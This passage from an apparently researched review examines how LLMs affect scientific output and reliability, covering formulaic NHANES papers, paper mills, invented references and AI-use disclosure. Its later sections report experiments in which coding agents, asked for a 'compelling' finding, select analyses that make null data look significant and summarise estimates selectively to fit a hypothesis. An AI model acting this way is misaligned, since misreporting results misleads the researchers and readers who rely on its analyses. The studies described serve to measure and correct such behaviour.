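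Chance would produce much of that spread. The higher of two dice averages 4.5 and the lower 2.5, while the highest of three averages 5.0 and the lowest 2.0. Likewise, when authors publish more articles, their best should be better and their worst should be worse, even if the articles are no different on average. When Filimonovic and colleagues compared authors with the same number of articles, the decline in their worst articles largely disappeared, but the improvement in their best remained. Some authors may therefore have spent part of the time they saved on their most promising project. This is evidence against the prediction that people who can write faster will simply produce more papers of lower quality.

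### How much of the gain do the tools cause?

Neither study was an experiment, and people who choose to use a new tool differ from those who do not. One problem is that both studies identify users with a detector, which can find AI only in work an author has posted or published.

An invented example shows how large the resulting bias could be. Suppose AI has no effect on output, authors post one paper a year on average, chance alone decides how many each one posts, and a detector flags one paper in five at random. Authors with at least one flagged paper in a year will still have posted 1.9 papers on average, compared with 0.8 for the others, because each extra paper is another chance to be flagged.

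Kusumegi and colleagues reduce this problem by counting an author as an adopter only in the months after the author's first flagged preprint. But a researcher with several nearly finished projects would post more papers in those months with or without an LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and report that their main results held up in many additional analyses.

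The timing of the social-science results suggests a similar effect. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Given the usual publication delays, many articles published in 2023 had been submitted before then, so faster drafting could not easily have produced a 19% gain that year. Part of that gain may reflect who adopted the tools early. The growth of the estimate from 19% to 72% is easier to explain as an effect of the tools, since both the models and people's skill in using them improved over those years.

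AI can help one group of authors publish more without increasing the total number of articles published. For example, 1,000 AI-assisted authors and 1,000 others might each publish one article a year in journals with room for 2,000. If the assisted authors began to win 1,265 of those places, leaving 735 for the others, they would publish 72% more than the others, but the total would stay the same. Journals do expand, but Elsevier's published articles grew at only their usual rate in early 2026, while submissions rose three times as fast. Some displacement therefore seems likely, and the researchers who lose places would include careful people who write without AI, even if nobody's methods changed.

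Shared authorship can also inflate the figures. If two colleagues who used to write separately put both names on each other's papers, each one's paper count doubles, though the total number of papers stays the same. Filimonovic and colleagues found that AI-assisted authors worked with more co-authors. But these authors also published more solo papers, which co-authorship cannot explain, and the overall gain remained after adjusting for collaboration patterns.

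Liu and colleagues found a much weaker link between AI use and output among biomedical scientists who published both before and after ChatGPT. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of AI-generated sentences was associated with about a quarter of a paper more for first authors, who usually do the drafting, and a third of a paper more for corresponding authors, who usually oversee the project. Average output fell slightly over the same period, perhaps because the pandemic had temporarily raised it. A weaker link makes sense in a field where most of the work is in the laboratory or with patients, though it does not fit well with the 53% rise on bioRxiv. The two estimates are hard to compare directly because Liu and colleagues measured how heavily authors used AI, while Kusumegi and colleagues compared users with non-users.

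### Reading more widely, studying fewer topics

AI writing tools may save careful researchers time on writing. They may also help these researchers find relevant earlier work, which could keep them from testing ideas that others have already ruled out.

Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to study how LLMs affect what people read. In February 2023 Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine, Bing, while Google had no equivalent. After the change, people who arrived from Bing opened books 26% more often than people who arrived from Google, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Authors who adopted LLMs also became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months younger on average. The study found no sign that they concentrated on famous papers, which some critics had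 feared would happen.

The search engine comparison is stronger evidence than the author comparison because Microsoft, not individual researchers, chose the date of the change. Neither shows that people read the works more carefully, since an author can cite an LLM-suggested book without opening it.

Hao and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging result in a study of 41 million papers, though they examined AI as a research method, not LLMs as writing tools. According to Filimonovic and colleagues' summary, AI raises individual scientists' output and citations but reduces the diversity of topics that science pursues. Both results could be true, since each researcher might read more widely while the field converges on problems that suit AI. Convergence could help reliability by putting more teams in a position to notice a mistake. It could also create more races to publish first, and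 such races lowered the quality of work in structural biology.

### Researchers writing in a second language

The fastest adopters of AI writing are mostly less established scientists, not established ones trying to publish even more. Liu and colleagues found that AI-generated text increased more among corresponding authors who had fewer publications and citations, were earlier in their careers, or worked at lower-ranked institutions. It also increased more in countries with lower English proficiency. From 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, the average share of AI-generated text rose by 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands, which ranks first for proficiency, and by 10.2 points in China, which ranks 91st.

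AI text increased more in papers whose first authors had published more in the most recent two years, particularly outside English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues caution that recent output is not a direct measure of pressure to publish. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the heaviest users were already working at a fast pace.

For many of the others, English is an obstacle unrelated to the quality of their research. Suppose two equally careful scientists spend 12 months on each study before writing it up in English, which takes one of them two months and the other four. The slower writer publishes an eighth fewer papers over a career. If an LLM cuts both drafting times to a few days, the gap almost vanishes and neither has become less careful. The preprint data fit this account, since the gains were largest among researchers with Asian names working in Asia. Filimonovic and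 colleagues likewise found the largest gains among early-career researchers and those in countries whose languages are furthest from English.

Some of the extra papers are therefore sound studies that would otherwise have appeared later or not at all. Some of this benefit could be lost if reviewers start to treat LLM prose as a sign of weak work, or if they rely more on an author's institution because prose no longer helps them judge quality. Kusumegi and colleagues warn about the second possibility, which would hurt many of the researchers the tools have helped.

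### What acceptance reveals about errors

Kusumegi and colleagues judged quality by whether a paper appeared in a peer-reviewed venue and by reviewers' scores, and Filimonovic and colleagues used journal prestige. These are poor measures of reliability because journals also select for novelty and importance, and reviewers miss most errors.

Suppose 20% of submissions contain a serious error, reviewers catch 30% of those errors and reject the papers, and journals accept half of everything else. The acceptance rate is then 47%. If the share of submissions with a serious error doubles to 40%, the acceptance rate falls only to 44%, and ordinary differences between fields or years could easily hide that change. Yet the share of accepted papers with a serious error rises from 15% to 32%. The steady journal rankings in the social sciences are therefore equally compatible with a large increase in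 errors, no increase, or a decrease.

Filimonovic and colleagues also fix each journal's ranking at its 2019 level, so that a change in a journal's prestige isn't mistaken for a change in its authors' work. But if an overloaded journal has lowered its standards since then, its articles still count as highly as before.

The reversal in the preprint data is similarly hard to interpret. Reviewers may have given lower scores to AI-assisted papers with complex prose because the findings were wrong, or because they were correct but minor. Both kinds of paper add to the reviewing load, but only wrong findings would make the literature less reliable.

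Retractions measure reliability more directly, but journals often take years to issue them, so an early comparison would miss most of the errors in recent papers. Replication is a better test but takes even longer. The SCORE programme tested papers from 2009 to 2018, before researchers had LLMs. A similar programme for papers published since 2023 could compare AI-assisted and unassisted work in the same journals, if its organisers had a better way than vocabulary to tell them apart.

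## Case studies of mass-produced papers and invented references

Acceptance rates and journal rankings reveal little about errors, so some researchers have examined the papers themselves. One group collected hundreds of near-identical health studies and redid part of the statistics. Others have checked whether cited works exist.

### A template for health papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of about 10,000 people in the United States every two years. Anyone can download the results, and the latest release has more than 700 variables.

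Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, looked for papers that used the survey to report a statistically significant association between a single factor, such as a blood marker or a dietary habit, and a single condition, such as depression. Most used the same method, which estimates how the odds of the condition change with the factor after adjusting for things like age, sex and smoking. An author can produce a new paper by changing the factor or the condition, or by swapping the two. Conditions like depression have many interacting causes, so a study of one factor explains little about why people become ill.

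A search found 341 such papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search covered only papers with certain words in their titles, such as "NHANES" and "association", so it probably missed many. Part of the rise could also come from a fashion for such titles.

### How unrelated variables produce findings

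Suppose a team takes 40 factors and 25 conditions from the survey and tests all 1,000 pairs, though no factor is related to any of the conditions. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 pairs will look significant by chance. The team could then write 50 papers with real data, correct arithmetic and reproducible results, but every finding would be false.

The team can get more significant results by choosing which survey years to include. If it tries three separate periods for each pair, each pair has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of giving at least one significant result. The team then has about 143 findings to publish instead of 50.

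Statisticians require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The simplest method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold would fall from 5% to 0.005%, and the chance of any false positive in the whole search would be about one in twenty. But someone who reads one of the 50 papers does not know about the other 999 tests. Even if nobody searched the data, and 1,000 teams each tested one pair in good faith but published only significant results, about 50 false findings would still appear.

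Suchak and colleagues applied a correction for multiple testing to the 28 papers on depression, the condition with the most papers. Each paper reported a p-value (the chance of an association at least that strong if none existed) below 0.05, and none allowed for the other tests. When they treated the 28 papers as one search, 13 of the results remained significant.

Their method, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, ranks the findings from the smallest p-value to the largest and keeps everything up to the last rank *k* at which

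*p* ≤ *k* × 0.05 ÷ (28 × 3.93)

The 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28, and it allows for related variables. At rank 13 the p-value is 0.002, below the limit of 0.0059, and no later finding falls below its limit.

The number of findings that survive depends heavily on the 3.93 factor. A more common version of the method leaves it out, and all 28 findings would pass that version, since the largest p-value is 0.044 and the limit at rank 28 is 0.05. Multiplying 28 by 3.93 gives 110, so the stricter version has the same effect as assuming that researchers ran about 82 other tests on depression and did not report them. That seems reasonable for a survey with 700 variables, but nobody knows how many unreported tests there were.

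Correcting for multiple tests guards only against chance associations. Two things can also be associated because both depend on a third, such as poverty. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. In a more thorough analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and reliable access to food. Other authors have cited the three simple papers about 15 times as often as the thorough one.

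Suchak and colleagues also checked which survey years authors had used. Of 14 papers about one blood marker of inflammation, ten left out available years of data. Two papers linked the marker to diabetes, one using 2003 to 2018 and the other 2017 to 2020, although data ran from 1999 to 2020. Some gaps are small, such as in a study of kidney stones that stopped at 2018 instead of 2020. Authors may also have had good reasons that their papers do not give. The missing years are a warning sign, but they do not prove that anyone searched for a period that gave a favorable result.

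### Did AI cause the flood?

The growth in papers began without ChatGPT and did not speed up after its release. Suchak and colleagues' counts imply 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 and 11 in 2021. The 190 papers in 2024 up to 9 October correspond to about 245 for a full year, so the number roughly tripled each year from 2021 onwards. ChatGPT was released too late in 2022 to have helped with most of that year's papers. LLMs may still have helped to sustain the growth, since tripling from 82 papers takes much more work than tripling from 11.

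Easier access to the data is a rival explanation. Free software packages can download NHANES data and prepare it for analysis, and at least one of them dates from before 2020. Incentives are another possible explanation. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a lead author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 since then. Suchak and colleagues suggest that different incentives in China may be responsible, or that a few small groups learned to produce these papers in bulk. However, Chinese universities were rewarding publication long before 2021, so incentives explain the large share of lead authors in China better than the timing of the increase.

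These causes probably reinforce each other. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, blame the combination of open data, machine-learning software, more computing power and generative AI. The earlier calculation of drafting time is consistent with this, since a quick reanalysis of existing data was among the cases where an LLM saved the largest share of the work.

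### Other databases, and the journals' response

The pattern extends beyond NHANES. According to Briefly's *Low-quality papers based on public health data are flooding the scientific literature*, a digest of a July 2025 *Nature* news story, papers using data from major health databases rose from about 4,000 in 2021 to 11,500 in 2024. The analysis behind that story covered five open databases. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined 36 datasets and found nine with signs of exploitation by paper mills, such as formulaic titles and a sudden change in where authors worked. Researchers published 7,655 papers using those nine in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025 based on the earlier trend was only about 11,400, roughly half the actual total. Output rose 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold elsewhere.

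Not all of the unexpected papers are bad, and the nine datasets stand out partly because the researchers were looking for unusual growth. But many of the extra papers add nothing new. Maupin and colleagues searched for NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same condition in the same population, and found 411 papers on 156 pairings. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same dietary and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. Because all six used the same survey, they provide little more evidence than one paper would, though a reader might take them for six separate confirmations.

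Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies that rest on NHANES alone. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), Frontiers now requires authors to confirm findings from any health dataset with independent data. One Frontiers journal has rejected 739 papers based on the US database of drug side effects since July 2024. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such rules may send weak papers to other journals instead of reducing their number.

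### Paper mills before and after LLMs

Paper mills could have written some of the NHANES papers, but Suchak and colleagues say they are not attributing individual papers to mills. Mills also predate LLMs. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites a very uncertain estimate that they produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, compiled a list of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles from experts' collections. The number of such articles doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that people have been looking harder for fraud, so the count could rise even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

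Demand comes largely from people who need publications. In a 2022–2023 survey that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China said they had bought or sold papers, written papers for others or let others write for them.

To meet this demand, a mill has to get its papers accepted as well as written. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* who had unusual records or links to editors who did. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30% of the articles it later retracted. The researchers also tracked a business that guarantees publication in journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and when a major index dropped some of them, the business replaced them with others. Some of the journals had low editorial standards,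 and one on HIV/AIDS care published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

Richardson and colleagues gathered their data by early 2024, so most of the growth they describe took place before LLMs were in wide use. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles, then used it to screen 2.65 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9%. The number of flagged papers grew exponentially to a peak in 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024.

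Scancar and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall. Publishers may have started to succeed against paper mills, PubMed may have been slow to list recent papers, or mills may have replaced their old templates with AI-written text that the detector misses. In the last case, mill output could still be growing.

Scancar and colleagues also calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the papers the detector flagged would be false alarms. The share of false alarms could be higher, because the genuine papers they used for comparison came mostly from elite journals or from Nordic and Taiwanese teams, and ordinary honest papers may look more like mill papers than those do.

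So the evidence does not settle whether AI has enlarged the mills. The earlier arithmetic implied that easier writing would help fabricators most, because writing is their only work. But a mill with templates and a cooperative editor could already produce text easily, so it gains less from an LLM than a lone fabricator does. Mills may benefit more from using AI to avoid detection, since publishers' software looks for copied passages and odd phrases. AI can also help detect mills by searching for suspicious links between authors and editors, as Singer (2025) points out in *Confronting the inevitable*.

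### References to papers that do not exist

The link to AI is clearer for invented references, because careful authors almost never cite a work that does not exist, while LLMs often make up plausible ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which LLMs invented 20% to 91% of the references they generated, depending on the model and the task.

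Zhao and colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in scholarly databases. Some references had always failed to match because of misprints or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase over the rate before LLMs. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical papers. They estimate that papers from 2025 in these four collections contain 146,932 invented references.

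An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, tried to confirm each invented reference. It checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 of 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives yearly rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a similar count for three leading conferences on language technology.

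| Literature | Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (*Lancet* audit) | 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| | 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| | First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |
| Language-technology conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | 2024 | 20 (0.28%) |
| | 2025 | 275 (2.59%) |

The problem has continued in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL, one of those conferences, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a leading computing education conference, up from 3 in 2025.

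Both large studies found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of the number of invented references differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The audit's count is probably too low. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many invented references it missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if anything besides AI made references harder to match after 2022.

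Errors in checking references can be large. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced. The software that read the references from PDF files had garbled them. Zhao and colleagues' baseline removes such errors only if they stay constant over time.

An invented reference does not make a paper's main finding false. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in untraceable references came mostly from papers in which only a small share of references were untraceable, while papers with mostly untraceable references remained rare. This suggests that many authors were doing real research but failed to check what an LLM had given them. A count of invented references is therefore a poor estimate of how many findings are wrong. It is better evidence of how much checking authors and reviewers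 do, because looking up a title takes a minute and has a definite answer.

Existing checks miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Reviewers are not expected to look up every reference, but this result is consistent with the trials in which they missed most planted errors. Invented references also tend to stay in print. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers.

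Zhao and colleagues also connect these errors to how much researchers publish. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. By 2025 the gap had almost closed, as one would expect if LLMs let some people publish more while checking less. But the comparison matched papers by field and date, not by the author's experience. New researchers normally publish more as their careers develop, so part of the catching up would have happened without AI.

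Software can look up references automatically, but a person still has to check the results. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, of which 33 had something wrong with them. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references. No tool of this kind detects when a real paper is cited for a claim it does not support, which Zhao and colleagues believe is more common.

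### How few authors disclose AI use

Researchers could attribute errors to AI more confidently if authors said when they had used it, but almost none do. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when they estimated that roughly 17% of text was AI-generated.

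The 0.1% figure probably understates disclosure. He and Bu looked only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for a separate statement just before the references. The average also includes papers from early 2023, when few authors had used an LLM, and papers whose authors never used one. In a smaller check cited in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), two of 200 randomly chosen articles (1%) had a disclosure statement. Even that is far below the 62% of researchers who say they have used AI at some point in their research or publishing.

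About 70% of the journals He and Bu studied had a policy on AI, usually requiring disclosure, but AI-generated text grew just as fast in those journals as in the others. He and Bu suggest that many authors do not know which uses they must declare, and that others fear reviewers will doubt their work if they disclose AI use.

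## Experiments and surveys on AI and research quality

Few authors disclose their use of AI, so researchers studying published papers have to guess which ones were written with its help. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding who gets an AI tool, or by giving the tool a research task themselves and checking the result.

In the best-known early experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Models have since improved so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest. The experiment supports the premise that AI makes drafting faster, but it did not test rigour, because graders judged only the finished text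 and press releases contain few claims that could fail a replication.

Trials of research itself are harder to run, and one study that seemed to offer such evidence is unusable. Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted it as a preprint in November 2024. Six months later, after reviewing the work, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

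### Whole papers from a pipeline

In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) automated most of the work behind a common kind of finance paper, which shows that some figure in companies' accounts predicts their stock returns. They searched more than 30,000 candidate predictors and kept the 96 that passed a strict series of tests. For each one, software produced a standard statistical report, and LLMs turned the report into three complete papers, each with its own introduction and its own theory of why the predictor worked. Some of the 288 papers cited studies that do not exist.

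The testing was stricter than in many papers written by people, since it compared each predictor with more than 200 that were already known. The theories are the weak point. An LLM that can write three explanations of a result after seeing it could presumably explain the opposite result too, so the explanations add no evidence. Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that the method could industrialise "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). In Stewart and Plotkin's model, theory protects a field because it stops laboratories from testing bad ideas. A theory that an LLM adds after the tests can't do that, though it looks the same to a reader. A less scrupulous researcher could run the same pipeline and keep every predictor that was significant at the 5% level. Even if none of the predictors worked, this would produce about 1,500 findings, each with a plausible theory attached.

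Few fully automated papers have gone through ordinary peer review. The one AI Scientist paper that passed, described earlier, reported a negative result at a workshop that welcomes such results. The system's developers withdrew the paper after review, as they had agreed to do. The developers of FARS gathered the reviews of its papers themselves. Achim cites a 2026 study by Oh and colleagues finding that AI-generated papers can look plausible even when the reasoning from their evidence to their claims is faulty.

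### Asking an agent for a compelling finding

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the skill to use the right method from the integrity to report what it shows, and a reliable analyst needs both. AI agents sometimes lack the skill, and *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that they make subtle errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests. Better models should make fewer such errors, but they could also become better at finding whatever result a researcher hopes for.

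Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested this second possibility by simulating a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The trial had 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes (nine measures, such as earnings and self-rated health, each taken after 6 and 12 months). The researchers gave the data to a coding agent and asked it for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. The agent could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

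OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 simulated datasets. Across four agents from leading companies, the rate ranged from 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Luna. Someone who tested all 18 outcomes and reported the best one would find a significant result by chance at most about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna's other choices must also have raised its rate. Luna also reported significant results in 97% of 102 datasets drawn from three published studies, in which the researchers had shuffled or invented the treatment so that it could have no effect.

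The agents' code was sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the finished analyses on new data with no effects, the results were significant 4% to 6% of the time, about the expected rate of false positives. A reviewer who inspected the code would find nothing wrong, and anyone who reran it on the original data would get the same answer, but the findings would almost never replicate in new data.

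The prompt told the agent to explore the data freely and to discuss the exploratory nature of what it found. A researcher who treated the finding as an idea for the next study would do no harm. Publishing it as though it had been the plan all along would be harmful, and a productivity incentive encourages researchers to do that.

Agents have one advantage over human analysts here, which is that a researcher can wipe an agent's memory and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the reported p-value. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and the rest. Finally, they let a fresh copy of the agent loose on a number of each kind and count how often it picks the same analysis again. If *u* is the reported p-value,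 *a*₁ the rate of picking the analysis again on favourable subsamples and *a*₀ the rate on the others, then

corrected p-value = *u* × *a*₁ ÷ [*u* × *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) × *a*₀]

In the simulated trials, the agent picked the same analysis again on about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. With those rates, a reported p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.40. If an agent ignores the results when choosing an analysis, the two rates are equal and the p-value stays the same.

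The correction removes most false findings but also some true ones. The table shows how often each method gave a significant result when the programme had no effect on employment and when it raised employment.

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's own p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (by design) | 98% | 2% |
| +6.2 percentage points | 79% | 100% | 50% |
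| +9.6 percentage points | 99% | 100% | 88% |

Choosing the test in advance is therefore still better for a researcher who knows what to look for. The correction also requires at least 240 extra runs of the agent per finding. It assumes that the researcher did not rewrite the prompt after seeing disappointing results, though a researcher under pressure might do so.

### When the conclusion moves and the numbers do not

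An AI agent can also misdescribe estimates without altering them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times under each of three instructions.

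| Instruction | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Take the role of a researcher who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The change from the first row to the second is small enough to be chance. In the third row, Claude Code reversed its verdict, although its estimates hardly changed. The share that were significant in the expected direction rose only from 19% to 26%. Under the neutral instruction, half of its conclusions quoted a decision rule it had written down beforehand, such as requiring four of six results to be significant, but only two of the 20 did under the third instruction. The summary would have misled a reader who had not seen the full set of estimates.

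Without such instructions, the agents compared well with people. They concluded that the data supported the hypothesis about as often as human teams did (8 of 72). About 42% of the estimates from a sample of 20 human teams were significant in one direction or the other, compared with 23% for Claude Code and 39% for Codex. Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per attempt, three times as many as a typical human team. In 90% of its plans, it proposed checking whether dropping any one country changed the answer. None of the human plans mentioned this check, but they were brief, so some teams may have done it anyway. An honest researcher who gives a neutral instruction may therefore get a more thorough analysis than they would have done alone.

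How agents respond to pressure depends on the model and the wording of the request. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents took on political views about immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. The pattern vanished with two newer models. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment in which models refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct but searched for them when the request sounded more respectable. The search inflated results more in research designs that left more choices open. For example, a survey with hundreds of variables leaves an agent more choices than a trial with one planned outcome.

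Researchers also use LLMs as instruments, for example to label thousands of documents by topic before a statistical analysis. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt can change the labels enough to reverse the conclusion. Preregistration normally limits such choices, but *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can run the model privately first and then register whichever prompt gave the result they wanted. It proposes committing to an analysis with a model that does not yet exist.

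### Agents that check published work

To make research more reliable, AI would have to help most with checking. The main randomised trial used tools from 2024 and had discouraging results. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025), Brodeur and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Teams with AI assistance succeeded about as often as teams without it. Teams that mostly left the work to the AI had a success rate 57 percentage points below that of the unassisted teams. The unassisted teams also found an average of 0.7 more major errors per team than the assisted ones.

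Coding agents have since done better than the earlier result for AI working alone. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their two agents to reproduce 72 estimates from the original study of immigration and social policy. With the original code, both agents matched the published numbers. Without it, they rarely matched the numbers exactly, but they often got the direction and statistical significance right. They did so for 69% to 78% of the estimates when they had only a description of the methods, and for more than 91% when they had the exact model specifications.

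Many of the remaining failures came from gaps in the paper. For instance, neither the article nor its supplement explained how to handle a code in the income data that meant "no answer", so agents made different reasonable choices and their samples varied by up to about 1,000 people. The agents' work also exposed a misprint in the paper, which marked a result with two significance stars when the test statistic justified only one.

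How well AI agents reproduce research still depends on the setup. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code repaired outdated or incompatible software without being told to, while Codex did not do so consistently. Codex averaged 47% accuracy on the individual tasks when given the same prompt as Claude Code, and the researchers wrote a separate prompt for it.

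These successes do not overturn the trial's other finding, that people with an AI assistant noticed fewer serious errors than people without one. Agents that can rerun code easily might give researchers more time to consider whether the analysis makes sense, or might encourage them to stop thinking once the numbers match. Matching numbers are weak evidence against selective analysis, since Luna's false findings came from sound code.

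AI can also look for mistakes without rerunning anything. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to search papers from leading AI conferences for objective errors only, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. At NeurIPS, a major AI conference, the average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The rise could reflect less careful work, or longer papers with more room for mistakes.

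AI also helps reviewers with the parts of a review that have no definite answer. In a trial covering about 20,000 reviews for the ICLR 2025 conference, organisers randomly chose which reviewers would get automated feedback on their drafts. Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and that evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. More informative reviews help authors, but the trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors. AI review tools can also be misled, so a favourable automated review does not prove that a paper is sound.

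### What scientists say about their time

Surveys cover a much wider range of scientists than the experiments do, but provide weaker evidence. The most informative is by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), those who reported a net time saving gained just under seven hours a week on average.

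Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it verifying AI output, and 89% spent more than a tenth. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. A high figure could mean that AI output is often wrong or that scientists are being careful. The scientists to worry about are those who spend almost no time checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that every publication system assumes the author has checked the work first, and that this assumption fails when one person can produce more than they can check.

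Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that verification means reading a proof or some code in mathematics or computer science, but can mean a laboratory experiment in the life sciences. Respondents in the life sciences spent the highest share of their saved time on verification.

In the survey, about 41% of respondents also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments.

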